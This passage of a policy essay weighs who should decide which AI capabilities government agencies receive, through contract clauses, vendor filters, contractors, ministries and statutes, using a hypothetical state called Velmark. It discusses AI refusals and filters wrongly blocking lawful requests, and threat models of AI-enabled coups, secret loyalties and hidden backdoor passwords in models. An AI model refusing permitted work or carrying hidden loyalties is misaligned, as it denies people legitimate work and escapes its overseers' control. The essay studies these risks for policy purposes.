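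In early 2026 GSA, the civilian purchasing office, proposed the same approach outside the Pentagon. Its draft clause would let agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose and would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause was still a draft when Tillipman described it in March, so it would not bind anyone until GSA put it into contracts.

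For a request r, a clause of this kind replaces the agency and mission rules with

allow(r) exactly when r is lawful

Legal differences between agencies would remain. Velmark's spy service still couldn't target residents, because the law forbids it. But the vendor couldn't reserve flaw-finding for the cyber defence agency, since the tax office may lawfully check its own filing system. Least privilege permits less than the law does, because the law allows officials to do many things their jobs don't require. Nearly every cell in Velmark's grid has some lawful use, so nearly every "no" the vendor had written would become a "yes".

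How much room remains depends on the exact wording:

| Wording | What it takes from the vendor | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agency may use the product for any lawful purpose | Usage limits beyond the law | Sell different products to different agencies |
| The product may not refuse because of vendor policy | Trained refusals and filters as well | Perhaps leave out a skill altogether |
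| The vendor must supply every capability it has | The choice of product | Decline the contract |

Hegseth's memo and GSA's draft both go beyond the first row, but as Tillipman describes them, neither clearly reaches the last. A model without a virology module is a borderline case under the middle row, because it can't do the work, but the vendor's policy is the only reason it can't. A vendor that wanted tiers would therefore have a reason to build them into separate products, which is slower and more expensive than writing a contract clause.

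A no-refusal rule has a sensible purpose. It would have spared the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention the refusals it got from the commercial Claude in 2025. Under such a rule, a government could still set tiers for its own agencies. For example, Velmark's digital ministry could sign an any-lawful-use contract and then turn off flaw-finding at the tax office.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

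OpenAI says it controls the safeguards around its model, and its contract permits use for all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if a safeguard blocks a lawful use. OpenAI could argue that the central clause mentions "safety and oversight protocols" and therefore allows filters. The Pentagon could answer that the phrase refers to the Pentagon's own protocols, and that Hegseth asked in his memo for models without such constraints. Tillipman reads the memo as covering technical limits as well as contractual ones.

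Altman has described the arrangement as one the government tolerates. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the Pentagon willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. That would make the filters depend on OpenAI's bargaining power, which will shrink if a rival's model is as good.

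A filter nevertheless has an advantage over a clause. If the vendor has only a clause, the agency can carry on while the vendor complains, but a filter stops the work and leaves the agency to complain. The agency can then press for a change, end the contract or, after the September ruling, perhaps treat the filter as a security risk. The delay is hard on an agency with urgent and legitimate work. In the earlier example of Velmark's million daily requests, a classifier with a 0.5% error rate would wrongly block about 5,000 a day, and each of those blocks might breach an any-lawful-use clause.

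The parties could settle most of this in advance by specifying in the contract which filters the vendor may run, how many lawful requests they may block, and who can override them. An inspector outside the requesting unit might have an hour to decide whether to release a blocked request, and would record the reason. The vendor would give up the final decision on individual requests but keep a filter that officials couldn't secretly switch off.

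### The contractor in the middle

Anthropic's limits reached the Pentagon through platform companies such as Palantir, which had accepted its usage policy and had their own contracts with the department. Tillipman points out that in such cases the vendor's direct agreement with the government may not determine how the model is used, because a commercial agreement between vendor and contractor governs instead. The usual division of rights would be roughly this, though the actual contracts may differ:

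| Right | Direct contract | Through a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a use | Vendor, to the agency | Vendor, to the contractor |
| Suspending service | Vendor, if the agreement allows it | Contractor, or the vendor if their agreement allows it |
| Claiming money for a breach | Vendor, from the agency | Vendor, from the contractor |
| Demanding a change to the model | Agency, from the vendor | Agency, from the contractor, which must then persuade the vendor |

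When an agency buys a model through a contractor, the vendor's usage limits bind the agency only if the contractor copies them into its own contract with the agency. Suppose a Velmark contractor promises the vendor that nobody will use the model to track journalists, but promises the border police a model for any lawful use. If the police ask for a lawful search on a journalist, the contractor must break one of these promises, and it will probably favour the police because they pay it. The vendor can then claim only against the contractor, even though the police ran the search, because the police never agreed to the limit.

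One department's ban can also lead contractors to drop a model from their work for other departments. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered that all current and future defence contracts include the ban on Anthropic's products. Before the San Francisco court intervened, one of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Lin later struck down Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, but the Washington ruling revived the concern. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that serves several departments may find that simpler than proving that it never uses Claude in its defence work, and the other departments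 would then lose the model too.

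## Should the vendor set the tiers?

A vendor's quarrel with one department can cost every other department its model, so it matters who draws up the tiers in the first place. The case for leaving this to the vendor has five premises:

1. The same capability carries different risks in different agencies and missions.
2. Someone can tell those uses apart.
3. Someone can make the limit hold.
4. The limit prevents more harm than it causes by denying legitimate work.
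5. The vendor is an acceptable party to set it.

The conclusion that vendors should grant capabilities agency by agency and mission by mission needs all five premises, but weaker conclusions need fewer. If only the premise about the vendor is false, a government should still have tiers, but somebody else should set them. If nobody can tell uses apart, limits by mission won't work, but a vendor could still limit access by agency or forbid a few things to every customer.

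### Risk, recognition, enforcement and cost

The same capability is clearly riskier in some agencies than in others. Velmark's tax office and border police could run the same comparison on the same records, but a tax inspector who misuses the result can send a false bill, while a border officer can put someone in a cell. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want strict rules for AI that investigates, prosecutes or imprisons people, but probably not for AI that designs leaflets for national parks. An agency's reputation is a poor guide to its risk, though. Like Barak, they worry about a tax agency whose AI audits political opponents, and they note that it might leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge.

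The vendor can seldom tell one use from another, though someone else often can. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that when Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit, Brad Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". By then the unit had stored millions of calls. A vendor that depends on newspapers to learn of misuse can react to it but can't screen for it. Velmark's digital ministry or a judge could check a case before the work starts, so limits by mission need one of them.

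A limit can be useful even if some agencies could get around it. Excluding Section 702 material from FBI searches by default stopped most accidental searches of it, and an agency can't use a skill missing from a model's weights unless it has the time and staff to retrain the model. A contract term holds only while the customer agrees with the vendor about its meaning. Cloud hosting falls between these technical limits and contract terms, and it may do less to prevent use in weapons than OpenAI claims. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots already do.

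Whether a limit does more good than harm depends heavily on how rare abuse is. Let b be the share of requests that are abusive, s the share of those that the limit stops, and w the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. If each abuse does harm H and each blocked legitimate request costs C, the limit is worth having when

b × s × H > (1 − b) × w × C

In a million requests, 100 of them bad, Velmark's hypothetical classifier blocked 95 of the bad requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. It is therefore worth using if an abuse is at least 53 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request, which seems likely if the abuse is jailing a journalist and the block delays an analyst by ten minutes. Withholding the capability completely would block all 100 bad requests and 999,900 legitimate ones, so an abuse would have to be about 10,000 times as bad to justify it. Withholding suits an agency with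 little legitimate need for the capability, such as a tax office that can ask the cyber defence agency to check its filing system.

The formula leaves out who bears the burden. Officers notice every request the system blocks and complain about it, but a traveller who avoids detention because of a limit doesn't know that it helped her. Limits adjusted only in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen.

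### Concentrated power

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs the help of soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might refuse or call a reporter. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, count the imperfect loyalty of government workers as a significant safeguard against tyranny. They fear that governments will replace these workers with "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever doing so helps their boss.

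In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a note that stops his medicine, and the prisoner loses much of his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune.

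*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize a country. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model that others trust. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as hacking or military planning.

For government use, they recommend that official AI systems serve no partisan interest, that armed forces buy from several providers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want AI companies to forbid help with coups in the rules they train their models to follow and in their terms for government customers. Governments should require such safeguards through purchasing terms and legislation.

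The vendor has a role in setting the tiers because it is outside the government's chain of command. Suppose Velmark's president orders the digital ministry to open bulk-data analysis to the border police just before an election. The president can replace a reluctant minister overnight but can't replace the vendor's managers.

The same argument is also a reason to watch the vendor. Davidson and colleagues include the leaders of AI companies among the people who might seize power, and a vendor's own staff are well placed to hide a loyalty in a model during training. Tiers can also create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. If Velmark's spy service has the best flaw-finding model and parliament's auditors have only a chatbot, the auditors will struggle to check the spies' work. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing capabilities among several independent groups.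 This is compatible with least privilege because auditors need the tools to examine what the spies did.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest building models that obey their users but refuse to break important laws, especially constitutional and criminal ones. This would limit officials without letting the vendor choose the limits. They consider it more legitimate than training a model on its developer's values, because elected legislatures make the laws and independent judges interpret them. According to the proceedings of a 2025 workshop at LawAI, a legal research institute, law, unlike morality, also has a small set of authoritative sources and established ways to settle disputes about them.

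Like an any-lawful-use clause, this proposal would let an agency do everything the law allows. Under the clause, the agency judges whether its own request is lawful, whereas a law-following model would check separately. The model might misread the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues would let it take some legal risks. Whoever trains it must also decide which laws it applies and how strictly, unless a legislature has specified this. The vendor would have less discretion than before, but still a good deal.

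### Limits without a vote

Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael argued against vendor limits in February. According to Breaking Defense (2026), he said he wouldn't let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", and added, "That is not democratic". He told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon wanted guardrails but that its suppliers would not set its rules.

Some of the Pentagon's critics partly agree. Heidy Khlaaf, who worries about models with few safeguards, told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over matters "that are ultimately state obligations". Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. Voters can't remove a vendor's policy staff, who may never have to explain in public why one agency got a capability and another didn't.

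But Congress hadn't passed an any-lawful-use rule either. That demand came from Hegseth's memo, so neither side's rule in February had been legislated. A vendor that declines to sell something also isn't making law, because the state can still do the work with its own staff or another supplier. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, wrote that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* describes this as ordinary bargaining, in which companies choose whether to meet the Pentagon's requirements and the Pentagon chooses its suppliers.

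That answer works while the buyer has a choice. In a competitive market, a refusal is plainly legitimate, and the customer can get around it in a few months. But if only one company can supply something that armies and hospitals need, its refusal determines what the state can do, which is close to governing. This is awkward for vendors, because their limits have the most effect when they are hardest to justify.

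Anthropic has tried to separate general limits from particular decisions. It said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it had never tried to restrict its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Two published bans that apply to every customer are consistent with that position. If a vendor made twelve separate grants to Velmark's agencies and revised them whenever a new model came out, that would be much harder to distinguish from running the government's business.

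### Commanders who depend on a supplier

Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems could take months, according to a Defense One report cited by Fortune (2026). After the order to phase it out, the armed forces kept using it in the war with Iran, where AI was helping them identify possible targets. Fortune reported in March that Michael worried a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military.

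Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* notes that even a slightly tighter restriction may break a working routine overnight, because an AI company can change its rules faster than a government can rewrite contracts or retrain staff. After Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit, the Israel Democracy Institute said "the push of a button in Redmond" had exposed a critical weakness in national security.

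A rogue developer could sabotage a model with or without usage limits, so a government should test every version and keep a second supplier whatever its contract permits. Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy from several providers would also help against sabotage.

A vendor can also keep its limits but agree not to change them without warning. It could fix an agency's tier for a year, promise 90 days' notice before narrowing it, and agree not to change anything during an operation. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because their structure removed the risk of a shutdown mid-operation. By this standard, Anthropic's right to withdraw cyber access in its "sole discretion" is reasonable for a small testing firm but unsuitable for an agency that protects hospitals.

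### Punishment and replacement

A government can punish a vendor for the limits it sets, as Anthropic found. Schneier on Security distinguishes losing a contract, which any supplier risks, from the further penalties that Hegseth threatened. Courts have disagreed about those penalties, so other vendors can't count on the courts to protect them. Tech Policy Press warns that some companies may leave the federal market if they have to give up all their conditions, and that others may weaken their safeguards to stay eligible.

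When a government punishes a vendor for setting a limit, it shows that a single company is badly placed to defend one. It doesn't show that the limit is wrong, or a government could win any argument by making threats. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A start-up with one large government customer could hardly afford a similar loss. If parliament wrote the same limit into law, the government would have no company to punish for it.

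Competitors are a problem even when nobody retaliates. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a healthy market for AI without legal constraints, because every constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals". The Pentagon's size adds to the pressure. It buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and its contract requirements can spread beyond military systems, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

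A vendor that refuses a government customer can lose work to rivals. When Microsoft withdrew services from Israel's Unit 8200, Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* described an opening for its competitors. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli office left after an internal investigation into its work with the defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. By then defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft expected to renew its own contract on a smaller scale, according to daily.dev's summary of the Globes report. Amazon and Google had held the Nimbus contract since 2021, so some of that work might have moved anyway.

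A vendor's refusal can still change the terms its replacement accepts. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's added surveillance clause to this backlash, not to any formal review. Anthropic lost the customer, but within three days OpenAI had accepted a limit that was missing from its first announcement.

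Vendors can't count on a boycott, and hardly anyone would join one over a tax office's access to flaw-finding capabilities. Public pressure can support a simple ban that people understand, but it does little to support a detailed set of tiers, because a competitor can offer broader access without anybody noticing.

### Four ways to divide the decision

Velmark could give the decision to the vendor alone, divide it, or keep it inside the state.

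| Arrangement | Who fills in the twelve cells | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor decides everything | The vendor's staff | Independent of the president | They know little about the agencies' work |
| Vendor sets a ceiling | The digital ministry, within the vendor's published limits | Each side decides what it knows best | A rival may offer a higher ceiling |
| Central office decides | The digital ministry | It can compare all four agencies | The president can overrule it |
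| Statute and outside audit | Agencies, under rules from parliament | Public rules with elected authors | Slow to change |

If the vendor alone set the tiers, it would probably vet agencies carefully before giving them hacking capabilities but hardly at all before letting them search travel histories, as Anthropic's cyber programme suggests.

**A central office**, such as the digital ministry, could set the tiers better because it sees what each agency already does. But American experience suggests that such an office may operate in private. The White House helped decide the NSA's access to Mythos. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that its abrupt push in June for limits on new models met swift opposition. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a later process between the White House and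 AI companies and reports that many details of that process remained confidential. In October the administration still hadn't published its framework for advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists basic uncertainties about the framework, including which models it covers and who may read it.

But secrecy isn't inevitable. GSA revised its draft AI clause and received public comments on the new version. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, and that some objections were about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Velmark's ministry could likewise publish its proposed grid and keep only the intelligence service's row secret.

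**Statute and audit.** O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund agencies' use of AI agents only if the government first shows, through a specified test, that the agents follow the law. Velmark's parliament could also restrict the purposes of use, for example by letting the border police search travel histories only under a numbered case, and have an outside auditor read the logs. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a hidden password might make a model stop following the law, so the test would have to look for one. They also acknowledge that in the United States such a condition might conflict with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, though they think there are good arguments that it wouldn't.

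*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Those provisions concern whether anyone should have a model, not how to set tiers, so they would leave all twelve of Velmark's cells empty.

A statute that listed capabilities would also be out of date within months. Parliament would do better to specify the permitted purposes and the required approvals and records in the statute, and let the ministry update the list of capabilities.

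A government that has no such statute would do best to start with a ceiling set by the vendor and have the ministry assign access beneath it. The vendor would forbid a few uses to everyone, say which capabilities need extra safeguards, and explain how its model tends to fail. The ministry would decide, for example, that the tax office can wait for a security check but the hospital team can't. This requires much less of the vendor than the full five-premise argument does, because the vendor doesn't need to know about missions or choose between agencies. The vendor's limits can also stay few enough for the public to know them and for parliament to replace them with its own.

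### A lawful order that most people would condemn

Suppose Velmark's law lets agencies buy personal data from brokers and analyse it as they like. The interior minister tells the border police to buy phone and browsing records on all ten million residents and use the model to give each person a loyalty score. This would be legal, but most residents would be appalled.

Astral Codex Ten uses a similar example and argues that American law mostly permits such analysis, except for certain phone location data that the Supreme Court protected in 2018. The main obstacle used to be labor. If a clerk needed half an hour per resident, the scores would take five million hours, or a year's work for about 2,800 people, and some of them would probably talk to a journalist. With a capable model, a few officials could finish the job without telling anyone else.

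A law-following model would carry out the order, because it refuses only what is illegal. The digital ministry could object, but the president could overrule it. Under a statute that did not address bought data, the auditor could only report the programme and hope that parliament acted. A vendor with a published ban on mass surveillance could refuse, but only if it hosted the model and noticed what the police were doing.

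Now suppose parliament has debated loyalty scores openly and voted for them, and most residents approve. The vendor may still decline to take part, as any company may turn down work it finds repugnant, but it can't claim to be acting for the public. It should let the government find another supplier, and the government shouldn't punish it for leaving.

A vendor can usually find out whether the legislature has considered a practice, though it can't reliably tell what most citizens think. If no law covers the practice because it used to be too expensive, the vendor's refusal gives the legislature time to decide, which is a more modest power than a permanent veto. For this to work, the vendor has to publish its ban in advance, since it may not be allowed to reveal a secret order later.

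### An emergency at the port

One night, malware disables the cyber defence agency's network and takes control of the fuel pumps at Velmark's largest port. The border police maintain the port's computers, and only their technicians can reach the machines. Their tier excludes flaw-finding, which they need to learn how the attacker got in.

If the vendor decides everything, one of its employees in another country has to work out whether the caller is a technician or the attacker. Under a ceiling or a central office, the ministry's duty officer can recognise the technicians and allow flaw-finding on the port's machines for 12 hours. Under a statute, the officer can do this only if parliament provided for emergencies, and otherwise has to break the law or let the fuel spill.

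None of them can help if the vendor left hacking skills out of the border police's copy of the model. The ministry would need to keep a complete copy in reserve, along with the computers to run it, and someone could steal that copy.

An emergency rule also gives a dishonest minister an excuse, so it should cover only some capabilities. It should exclude loyalty scoring, because nobody can recall ten million scores once officials have copied them. Flaw-finding is safer to include because if the border police keep it a day too long, the ministry can withdraw it and inspect what they scanned. The duty officer should be able to grant flaw-finding for a named target, with a report to the auditor the next morning, but not to authorise anything above the vendor's ceiling.

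That leaves emergencies in which the ceiling itself is the obstacle. According to The Republic, the Pentagon defended its position with the example of a laser that shoots down approaching drones, without waiting for a human, while soldiers on the base sleep. Astral Codex Ten, which criticises the Pentagon's terms, agrees that some autonomous defences, such as those that protect ships from missiles, are clearly appropriate. A ban on "autonomous weapons" might cover the laser, and a commander under attack has no time to ask the vendor. If the vendor's concern is machines that choose which people to kill, it should write the ban in those words, which would allow the laser.
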